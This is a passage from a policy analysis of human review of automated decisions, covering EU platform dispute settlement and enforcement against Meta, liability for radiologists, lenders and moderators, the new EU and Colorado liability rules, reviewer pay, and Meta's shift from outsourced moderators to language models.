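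Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find the content, or sent only the short description from the user's profile. In some cases they argued that suspensions for repeatedly sharing possible violations fell outside the dispute system, an argument Appeals Centre Europe rejects. If a platform cannot find the post that led to a suspension, it is hard to see how its reviewer could have checked the decision properly. But the content may be stored in a system that the staff who handle outside disputes cannot search, so their failure to find it does not prove that nobody reviewed it.

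Another dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, had similar results. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases and in 72.1% of those it reviewed on their substance. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the platform the user's explanation and invites it to reconsider. Platforms gave way early in the process in about 36% of completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Platforms therefore abandoned some of their own decisions when they looked again after hearing from the user.

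A platform may not act even when a user wins a dispute. TikTok handled the content as User Rights had recommended in about 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe had communicated more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

The dispute bodies also have their own interests. User Rights staff helped write the article by Eder and colleagues, and Sullivan and colleagues argue that the current fee structure rewards the number of cases rather than their quality. A body that depends on fees has a reason to attract users, and deciding in their favour might help. This is a good reason for someone else to check a sample of the decisions, though it does not show that they are wrong.

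### Enforcement against Meta

The Commission opened its case against Meta on 30 April 2024 and published the preliminary finding about unexplained appeals in October 2025. Ireland's media regulator had forwarded dozens of user complaints. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its reporting and appeal tools to comply.

This part of the case ended in a settlement. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that Meta's commitments were now legally binding and that the company had four months to carry them out. Users who contest a removal or a demotion, which makes a post less visible, will have a text box for their reasons and can attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). People reporting illegal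 content will reach the form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

The text box should help the woman who quoted the insult if someone reads what she writes. The success rate of complaints against hate speech removals, now near 12%, should rise after March 2027 if internal reviewers have been rejecting good complaints for lack of context. If the rate stays about the same, either context rarely mattered or the reviewers are not using it.

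In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) considers the improvements superficial and notes that unjustified account bans remain a problem. A text box is of limited use to users who do not know which post led to their ban. The commitments nevertheless spared Meta a possible fine.

Three days later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused the company of failing to protect users from scam adverts, partly by not giving them adequate tools to report the adverts. The Commission suggested giving human reviewers better training and more resources to recognise such adverts. Meta can still contest the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Appeals Centre Europe had examined 45 decisions by platforms to leave up suspected frauds and scams, and disagreed with 36 of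 them.

The Commission has been slower to act on appeals to outside dispute bodies. It discussed them with the largest platforms at a workshop in October 2026 and published an external study the following month. The Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* identifies problems with eligibility, the exchange of case information, how platforms tell users about these bodies, fees and the implementation of decisions, but does not assess whether any platform broke the law. On 4 December 2026, the Commission also asked the public for evidence on how the Digital Services Act is working, including its rules on internal complaints and outside disputes (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

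## Who is held liable when a reviewed decision is wrong

When an outside dispute body rules against Facebook, Facebook pays the fee, and the moderator who rejected the user's complaint takes no part in the case. A patient can sue a radiologist personally for missing a cancer, but a bakery that a bank wrongly turned down often has nobody to sue. Who is liable affects safety as well as fairness, because liability gives people a reason to prevent errors, though this only helps if they are able to prevent them.

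### Elish's moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person who works with an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The title compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the person protects the technology.

One of her two main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot, which needed them, returned control to the pilots. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up. The plane stalled, and recovering from a stall requires pointing the nose down. Four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, the plane hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

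American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, while Elish points to the plane's design. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the nose was extremely high and started again whenever a pilot lowered it, so the correct action set off the alarm. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

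Aviation rules make it hard to blame anything other than the pilot. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency.

Elish's other main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level. The operators inferred it from the level in a tank that stayed full throughout.

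She expected self-driving cars to produce more such cases. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who may have been watching a television programme on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Sometimes the machine or its manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries, when investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that an operator is more likely to become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a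 system's failure, when the press covers an accident immediately and the operator appears to have had a chance to intervene.

A mandatory reviewer always appears to have had the chance to intervene, because that is the job. But Elish chose a few famous accidents and studied how people perceived them, not what courts decided, so her work cannot show how often reviewers take the blame. "Little control" is also a matter of degree, since by her own account the Air France pilots had enough information to save the plane.

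### The radiologist who signs

In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the physician owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard in both countries is what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances. American juries usually decide this after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert.

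A radiologist has much more control than Elish's operators had, because she can examine the images herself and has years of training in doing so. She is closer to being a crumple zone when her hospital has chosen the software and set a pace that leaves no time for a careful search. Malpractice insurance usually pays the damages, but she still has to go through the lawsuit. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of being sued as a source of stress. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful errors, and another 41% wanted radiologists and manufacturers to share it.

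### How mock jurors judged the same mistake

Michael Bernstein, who led the earlier experiment with chest X-rays, and his colleagues tested how an AI result changes people's view of a radiologist's mistake. NEJM AI published the study on 22 May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

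The researchers randomly varied what participants were told about AI. The table gives the brain bleed results reported in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
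| The AI found the bleed | Almost 75% |

In every version, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm. She was much more likely to be held liable when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed it too, she was about as likely to be held liable as with no AI. The six-point gap between those two results could easily be chance, since each group had at most a few hundred people.

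Jurors have a reasonable argument for being harsher on a radiologist who ignores a correct warning than on one who never had a warning, because ignoring it seems more careless. How careless it is depends on how often the warnings are wrong. If nine out of ten are false alarms, a competent radiologist will dismiss most of them. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is always right, and telling participants about its error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

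Liability for dismissing an AI's warning can lead a reviewer to order a scan that is not worth doing. Suppose an AI flags a spot that has one chance in 5,000 of being a bleed, missing a bleed does $1 million of harm, and a follow-up scan costs $600. The scan would prevent an average of $200 of harm, so it is not worth doing. If the shares in the table were the radiologist's chances of losing in court, dismissing the spot would expose her to $150 in expected damages, compared with $112 if there had been no AI. The patient or an insurer pays for the scan. If the time and reputation she loses by ordering it are worth $130 to her, she will dismiss the spot when she works alone and order the scan when the AI has flagged it.

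Most real claims settle, so the dollar figures should not be taken literally. But Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, describes the same incentive: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests.

The incentive is weaker where the AI has flagged nothing. Missing a cancer that the software also missed carries about the same legal risk as missing it without AI, so the law gives the radiologist no extra reason to look for what the software missed. Telling jurors about error rates protects a radiologist who sensibly overrules a false alarm, but it also lowers her legal risk when she and the AI both miss something, which weakens her legal reason to keep searching.

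In a second experiment, the same group asked 282 people about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed that the AI flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after seeing the AI result, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. According to AJMC, it is unknown whether reading twice would also help a radiologist if the AI had missed the bleed.

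A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by having radiologists decide before they see the AI's answer, but this would not necessarily benefit patients. The radiologist in the story was wrong both times, and in the trial with recorded heart sounds, deciding first did not protect participants from bad advice.

### Whether experts judge differently from jurors

Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether physicians, who advise German courts, also penalise disagreement with AI. They described a cancer patient who suffered harm after receiving either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The patient's physician had accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation. Participants rated the physician's decision on a scale from 1 (least reasonable) to 7 (most reasonable).

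The researchers compared accepting the AI's advice with rejecting it. Grouping their averages by the dose the patient received separates the effect of the AI's support from the effect of the treatment.

| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
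| Non-standard | No | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For the same dose, every group gave a higher rating when the AI had recommended it, and four of the six gaps were statistically significant. The largest was among German physicians judging the non-standard dose, so the effect is not just a misunderstanding by laypeople. The results for the American public match those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

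Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage physicians from using AI. The same result is a problem for mandatory reviewers, whose job is to disagree when the machine is wrong. But the effect was modest, and even physicians who gave a non-standard dose against the AI's advice received an average rating above the middle of the scale. The experiment also used only one scenario, which involved treatment rather than imaging, and the patient was always harmed.

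### Where the loss falls in credit and moderation

Loan officers and moderators seldom face claims from the people whose cases they review. Applicants and users normally deal with the company. Under EU law, people can claim compensation from organisations that break the GDPR's rules, and users can claim it from platforms under the Digital Services Act.

| Wrong decision | The reviewer | The company | The affected person |
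|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist dismisses a cancer | May face a malpractice claim or lose her licence | May share liability | Suffers the injury; may receive compensation |
| A radiologist follows a false alarm | Seldom suffers any consequence | Often earns a fee for the extra scan | Has unnecessary tests |
| A loan officer upholds a wrong refusal | Usually suffers nothing, because nobody finds out | Loses some interest | Goes without the loan |
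| A loan officer approves a loan that defaults | Gets a worse performance record | Loses money | Is left with debt |
| A moderator upholds a wrong removal | May get a poor audit score or lose the job | May pay a dispute fee | Loses the post or account |

The company's responsibility may not help a refused applicant much. A lender can usually turn down a good borrower by honest mistake without breaking any law, so the applicant has no obvious claim unless the refusal was discriminatory or the lender broke a rule about data or procedure.

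A platform user has a similar difficulty, because the loss from one deleted post is hard to value and rarely justifies a lawsuit. Regulators can fine the platform, but the user does not receive the money. A contract moderator whose decisions often differ from the auditors' can lose the job without any court involvement. If the platform never showed the moderator the user's explanation, the moderator has become a crumple zone in Elish's sense, though the blame is imposed through an employment contract rather than liability law.

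### What the new European rules change

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the revised Product Liability Directive, could move some liability from radiologists to software companies. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim from the developer without proving negligence. The patient must still prove that the software was defective, that it caused the injury and how much damage resulted. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it if the patient shows that it is likely.

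Article 13 matters most for human review because it forbids courts to reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If defective software misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the developer still owes the patient full compensation. The developer may then try to recover part of the money from the hospital or the radiologist under national law.

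Human review could still affect whether the developer is liable, because it can affect whether the product counts as defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its instructions when they decide this. A developer could argue that software labelled "for use with a radiologist" need not find every tumour, so one miss does not prove a defect. If courts accept this argument too readily, the required human check will again protect the developer from liability.

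The directive does little for people refused a loan, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive doesn't cover money lost through AI agents either, and that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its own agent.

Many countries are also late in adopting the necessary laws. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline. Until a country changes its law, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

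A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue companies whose negligent use of AI caused harm. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped few people whose cases had a human reviewer, because its preamble excluded harm caused by a person who had merely taken an AI system's advice into account. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, claims outside product liability depend mainly on national law.

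### How Colorado divides fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts to allocate relative fault between the company that develops a decision system and the company that uses it, such as a lender, but only in claims of unlawful discrimination. The developer is liable only if the lender used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised or agreed to. This allocation does not include the individual loan officer.

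The Act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Without this rule, a large developer could require small lenders to cover its legal costs and would then have less reason to remove bias from its model. Both companies may still buy insurance.

When a court divides fault between companies, the applicant may not recover her full loss. Suppose the court awards her $100,000 and finds the lender 60% at fault and the developer 40%. If the developer is bankrupt, she may receive only $60,000, because the Act does not itself make each company responsible for the whole amount. Existing Colorado law might let her collect the rest from the lender. The EU directive lets a victim claim the full sum from any company liable under it.

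Developers will probably argue that the lender's human reviewer should have noticed the discrimination. Accepting that argument would shift fault to the lender, which chose the reviewer and can improve the process, but it would also give the developer less reason to fix the model. The experiment with Italian and German professionals also suggests that reviewers are poor at removing an AI's bias.

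### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

Suppose several hospitals use the same software on 100,000 head scans a year. Together, the software and the radiologists miss 20 bleeds they could have found, and each miss causes $100,000 of harm. The developer could retrain the software for $200,000 a year and prevent 15 of the misses. The hospitals could instead give radiologists two more minutes per scan, which would cost $600,000 and prevent 10. The radiologists cannot change the software or the time they have for each scan.

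| Who pays for the harm | What they do | Misses left | Harm plus prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients | Nothing | 20 | $2.0 million |
| The radiologists | Nothing that helps | 20 | $2.0 million |
| The hospitals | Pay for more reading time | 10 | $1.6 million |
| The developer | Retrains the software | 5 | $0.7 million |

Making the radiologists liable compensates the patients, which is a good reason to do it if nobody else would pay. But it doesn't prevent injuries, because the radiologists can't act on the incentive it creates. They might make matters worse by ordering unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

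Holding the reviewer liable can also remove the developer's incentive to retrain its system. If the developer bears all the damages, retraining saves it $1.5 million. If courts assign 90% of the fault to radiologists, retraining saves the developer only $150,000, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't retrain and all 20 misses remain. With these figures, retraining is worth its cost to the developer only if it bears at least 13% of the damages.

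A reviewer can sometimes prevent an error more cheaply than the developer. A radiologist, for example, can recognise a scanner artefact in seconds, whereas the developer may not have anticipated it. Courts rarely know what each precaution would have cost. Whoever is liable, hospitals could in principle negotiate a fix with the developer, but only if they know how often its software fails. Colorado's Act helps lenders get this kind of information by requiring developers to document known limitations and give instructions for human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly.

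In credit, the lender controls the model, the officers' time and the evidence they can obtain. An officer who has learned about a supply contract can prevent an error that the model cannot, so it makes sense to hold her accountable for ignoring it. Making her pay for defaults would mostly teach her to refuse loans. The company's control over the evidence is even clearer in content moderation. Meta has now promised a text box for explanations that its form did not collect, and disciplining moderators could not have supplied them.

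### The case for a named person

There is still a good argument for holding one person responsible for a decision, even if a company pays the damages. A company can treat compensation as a business expense, but a radiologist can lose her licence and, with it, her career. She therefore has a strong reason to refuse if her hospital tells her to sign reports without reading the images. Replacing her does not solve the hospital's problem, because every other licensed radiologist faces the same risk.

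A doctor who must sign off on automated diagnoses may notice a failing system long before the developer does, and her signature gives her some power to stop it. The patient gains someone who can explain the diagnosis and be questioned by a professional board. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

A licence alone does not ensure careful review. Licensed doctors at Cigna signed denials without opening patient files, according to ProPublica. The threat of losing a licence deters careless signing only if the licensing board is likely to discover and punish it, and if the doctor can refuse to sign that way without losing her job.

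The named person also does not have to be the last one to see the case. A hospital could make a senior physician answerable for which software it uses, how long radiologists have for each scan and when to switch off a failing system. With the necessary budget and authority, the physician could prevent errors that no individual radiologist can. Radiologists would still be responsible for their own readings, but not for missing things they did not have time to look for.

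## What reviewers are paid and whether review rules preserve their jobs

A radiologist, who can lose her licence over a bad report, earns more than five times as much as a typical American loan officer and about ten times as much as an American content moderator. Rules that require her signature probably contribute to the gap, but so do her long training and a shortage of radiologists. Whether review rules preserve jobs depends on how many decisions a person must review and how long each review must take, and legislators often specify neither. Meta is replacing many outside moderators with language models even though EU law requires that people be involved in handling complaints.

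### Pay and working conditions

The median American radiologist earned $420,860 a year in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons*. The median for loan officers was $76,690, according to the agency's *Loan Officers*. A much rougher figure for American content moderators comes from a careers website, The Interview Guys, whose *10 Best Content Moderation Jobs in 2026 (And How to Get Hired)* puts typical pay at $17 to $25 an hour. In Ghana, outsourced moderators working for Meta had a base wage of £65 a month, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), a British non-profit newsroom. Meta told the newsroom that it requires its contractors to pay moderators fairly.

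The last column of the table shows what 12 minutes of each reviewer's time costs in wages, assuming a 40-hour week.

| Reviewer | Pay | Approximate pay per hour | Wage cost of a 12-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, US | $420,860 a year | $202 | $40 |
| Loan officer, US | $76,690 a year | $37 | $7 |
| Content moderator, US | $35,000 to $52,000 a year | $17 to $25 | $3 to $5 |
| Outsourced moderator, Ghana | About $1,000 a year | 50 cents | 10 cents |

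Surveys of doctors give higher figures for radiologists. A Medscape survey that included about 177 radiologists found average pay of $571,000 (Stempniak, *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*). A larger survey by Doximity, a network for doctors, found an average of $609,684 (AuntMinnie, *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*). A few very high earners can raise these averages, and the government's wage data leave out the self-employed. Both surveys show radiologists' pay rising quickly. In Doximity's, it rose 6.6% in 2025, compared with 2% for physicians overall.

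Loan officers' pay varies widely, partly because many receive a commission on the loans they arrange. A tenth of them earn less than $39,430 and a tenth earn more than $153,180.

Moderators often work under much worse conditions than the other two groups. Outsourced moderators in Europe have described constant surveillance, burnout and performance targets that left no time for adequate breaks, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Many are migrants whose visas depend on the job, so complaining about a target is risky.

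Facebook moderators employed in Kenya by the contractor Sama reported low pay, trauma, intimidation and union-busting (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025). More than 100 former outsourced workers in Kenya are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions (Nabiswa, *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*). The dispute continued in November 2026, when *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that moderators in Nairobi said the work had damaged their mental health.

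### Why the gaps are so large

Licensing limits who can work as a radiologist. After a first degree, a radiologist needs four years of medical school, a residency of at least three years, and a state licence. Hospitals that need more radiologists must therefore wait years for new ones or outbid each other for those already working. They also cannot save money by sending scans to an unlicensed reader abroad.

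Hospitals have another reason to pay the physician well. Medicare pays the physician's fee only for a written interpretation, so each report she signs brings in money. A platform earns no fee when a moderator restores a post.

Loan officers are much easier to replace than radiologists. They typically need a degree and some training on the job. Those who arrange mortgages also need a licence, which they can get by taking courses, passing an exam and clearing background and credit checks. Much of their value to a bank comes from selling, since many find clients and guide them through the application.

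A platform can hire a moderator wherever people speak the right language. Companies such as Meta and TikTok generally use contractors, so moderators in Accra, Nairobi and Dublin may compete for some of the same contracts. Lack of education does not always explain the low pay. For *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, Hellerstein (2023) interviewed a moderator at Sama who had taught science to university students.

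Low wages also mean platforms could afford longer reviews. Spending five minutes on every complaint that EU users made to Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2025 would have cost about $32 million in wages at $25 an hour. Meta's net profit in 2024 was $62 billion. Managers, office space and contractors' margins would add to the cost, but the total would still be small for a company of Meta's size.

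### Whether higher pay buys better review

The pay gaps do not show that better-paid people are better reviewers, because radiologists, loan officers and moderators do different work, and nobody can fairly compare a missed tumour with a wrongly deleted post. An employer could measure the effect of pay by giving a random group of its reviewers a raise, keeping everyone's training and time per case the same, and comparing the two groups' catch rates and false override rates.

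Higher pay could improve review by attracting more skilled reviewers and persuading experienced ones to stay. It also gives them more to lose if they are fired, though this matters only if the employer is likely to discover the errors they miss.

Good pay cannot make up for a lack of time, however. In Doximity's survey, about three out of four physicians said that staff shortages and other pressures had compromised the quality of care they gave in the past year. The survey covered physicians of all kinds and relied on their judgments of their own work.

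Employers and insurers can also pay for the use of a tool whether or not it improves reviewers' work. From 2001, Medicare paid extra for mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection, at one point $7 each, and by 2010 radiologists used the software for about 74% of American mammograms. Works in Progress describes an analysis of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted such software, doctors did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

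A loan officer's commission creates a similar problem. If it depends on the number of loans she makes, it rewards her for overriding refusals, including the correct ones. A bonus based only on keeping defaults low discourages her from overriding a refusal even when it was a mistake.

### How many reviewers a rule requires

The number of reviewers an employer needs is

reviewers = decisions × share reviewed × time per review ÷ hours per reviewer

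Suppose a company makes 70,000 decisions a month, a person spends six minutes reviewing each one, and each reviewer has 140 hours a month for this work. The reviews take 7,000 hours a month, so the company needs 50 reviewers. If new software then halves the time per review by collecting the documents in advance, and the number of decisions doubles, the company still needs 50 reviewers.

The table shows how different rules could change that number.

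| Situation | Decisions a month | Share reviewed | Time per review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new software | 70,000 | 100% | 6 minutes | 50 |
| Time halves and volume doubles | 140,000 | 100% | 3 minutes | 50 |
| A rule fixes the share, and the company cuts the time | 140,000 | 100% | 10 seconds | 3 |
| A rule fixes the time, and the company cuts the share | 140,000 | 5% | 6 minutes | 5 |
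| A rule fixes both | 140,000 | 100% | 6 minutes | 100 |

A rule that sets neither the share of decisions to be reviewed nor the time to be spent on each could leave a company with a single reviewer. Setting one protects jobs only if the company does not cut the other. A court might decide that ten seconds is too short for a meaningful review. A vague standard would then impose a minimum time, but employers would not know what it was until a judge ruled.

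A rule requiring six minutes per review would not guarantee reviewers' jobs. At a loan officer's wage, a six-minute review costs about $3.70, twice as much as a three-minute one. If the extra cost makes small loans unprofitable, the bank may stop offering them and need fewer reviewers. The rule would also keep reviewers spending six minutes on cases they could now handle equally well in three.

Rules that provide review only on request usually create little work. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people a year, 5% of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour. That is 2,500 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs.

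### Why demand for radiologists kept growing

American radiologists have so far done well despite a decade of predictions that software would replace them. Works in Progress reports that diagnostic radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were also at a record high. Forecasts are more modest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects jobs to grow 3%, from 28,700 in 2025 to 29,600 in 2035, the same rate as for all occupations. Knowable Magazine cites a projected increase of at least 26% over three decades, and a 26% increase would average less than 1% a year.

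Works in Progress gives three reasons why demand for radiologists has held up. Software often performs worse in hospitals than in tests, regulators and insurers are reluctant to accept it without a physician, and reading images is only part of a radiologist's work. The rest includes supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching, although not every radiologist does all of these.

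Insurance is a separate obstacle from the licensing and payment rules. Insurers worry that one faulty program could injure many patients at once and lead to very large claims, and many malpractice policies now cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed. A hospital that let software sign its reports might therefore have to pay any damages itself. The maker of IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a physician, deals with this by promising to cover damages from the program's errors if the clinic has followed the instructions.

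These rules help explain why software has not taken over reading scans. They cannot explain why demand for radiologists rose, because hospitals already needed a physician to interpret scans before modern AI. In the formula, the rules kept the share reviewed near 100% while the number of scans grew.

When radiologists read faster, the same review rule can leave them with more work or less, depending on how much the number of scans grows. After Vancouver General Hospital switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s, its radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans, but the hospital laid off no radiologists. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. If scans of both kinds had grown by 60% at a hospital with Vancouver's productivity gains, it would have needed 26% more reading time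 for X-rays and 19% less for CT scans. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from two countries.

If the rules disappeared, the shortage might also protect radiologists' jobs at first. If a hospital has 100 posts for radiologists and cannot fill ten of them, software that takes over 10% of the work would remove the vacancies first. Radiologists might still lose bargaining power and some of their pay rises.

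### The proposal to replace radiologists in New York

On 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel of hospital executives that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system*. Katz proposed letting AI read mammograms first and having radiologists check only the abnormal ones, which he said could produce major savings. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said this would be "a game-changer".

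Another panellist, David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that his network's AI was better than people. When it clears a woman who is not at high risk, he said, it is wrong about three times in 10,000. In the Swedish trial, about 18 of every 10,000 women who had standard double reading developed an interval cancer within two years. Lubarsky's figure would be remarkable if it included cancers that appeared later, but Radiology Business gives no follow-up period. A hospital that counted only the cancers its radiologists noticed at the time would get a much lower figure than one that followed the women for two years.

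Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that any attempt to use AI-only readings would immediately harm and kill patients. The German screening study suggests a smaller risk for mammograms that software labels normal, since radiologists found cancer in only about one in 5,800 of them. Suhail's objection is stronger for complex scans, where a radiologist may have to look for dozens of problems.

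Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, questioned the savings from replacing radiology staff with software. The department has a $9.2 billion annual budget and expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years, but it spends less than 1% of its budget on radiology staff, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Replacing the entire staff would save less than $92 million a year, or under 8% of the deficit, before the cost of the software.

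In *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, Seth adds that a hospital without a radiologist would lose the clear chain of responsibility, because software vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. Seth is a radiologist at Rad AI, which sells software for radiologists, so he has an interest in keeping them in the process. Katz also has an interest, since he has to pay them, but neither man's interest shows whether the plan is safe.

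Katz's proposal for mammograms would probably replace fewer radiologists than his remark suggests. Suppose a hospital's radiologists spend a tenth of their time on screening mammograms and software clears 57% of these, as in the German study. Leaving the cleared exams unread would free less than 6% of their time. Including X-rays, which Katz also mentioned, could free more. The panel discussed changing New York's state rules, but that would not be enough for mammograms, because federal rules require every report to name the physician who interpreted the exam.

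### Meta's cuts to outside moderators

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside companies for content moderation and more on AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture among the companies whose moderators Meta has used. Meta expects the change to take several years and says people will still review content. It wants AI to take over tasks such as repetitive reviews of graphic posts and detecting scams, according to RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*.

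Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have already taken over half of the requests that would otherwise have gone to human reviewers, and that Meta aims for nine out of ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. If models handle half of the reviews and each human review takes as long as before, the total number of reviews would have to double to keep the same number of human reviewers employed.

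Contractors are losing jobs first. Covalen, which moderates content for Meta in Dublin, began consultations on up to 720 layoffs, its second large round in six months, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Covalen layoffs hit hundreds as Meta shifts to AI moderation*. Some of these workers checked the output of Meta's AI products and wrote prompts to test the products' safeguards. Shopifreaks' *Meta contractors at Dublin AI labeling firm Covalen protest layoffs* (2026) reports that many will get no severance pay because they have worked there less than two years, and that Covalen offered the others the legal minimum of two weeks' pay per year of service.

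AI may not be the cause of every lost contract. Before the March announcement, Telus International had planned to lay off up to 2,000 people in Barcelona after Meta ended its contract there, according to People Matters' *Meta ends contract, prompting layoffs of 2,000 employees*. A platform can end a contract because it has changed its rules, moved the work to another country or automated it, and the number of layoffs doesn't show which.

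The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means, but it offers moderators little protection because it doesn't apply this rule to the much larger number of original decisions. It also sets no minimum time for a review and does not require reviewers to work in Europe. If staff spent five seconds confirming each decision proposed by software, about 25 people could handle every EU complaint to Facebook and Instagram, compared with 1,500 for five-minute reviews. Regulators might well reject five-second reviews, but the wording of the law gives Meta wide discretion to choose a staffing level between 25 and 1,500.

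Losing human reviewers does not necessarily lead to more mistakes. In Meta's internal tests, language models made an average of 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. But an average can hide poor results in particular languages or on difficult subjects such as satire. Some Meta employees think the company is moving too fast and lacks adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies.

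The models learned partly from the decisions of people who reviewed appeals. As Meta employs fewer reviewers, it will have fewer new human decisions for correcting the models when its rules or users' language change. Keeping some reviewers for this purpose could make sense even if the models are more accurate, but it would take far fewer people than reviewing every case.

### Loan officers after automation

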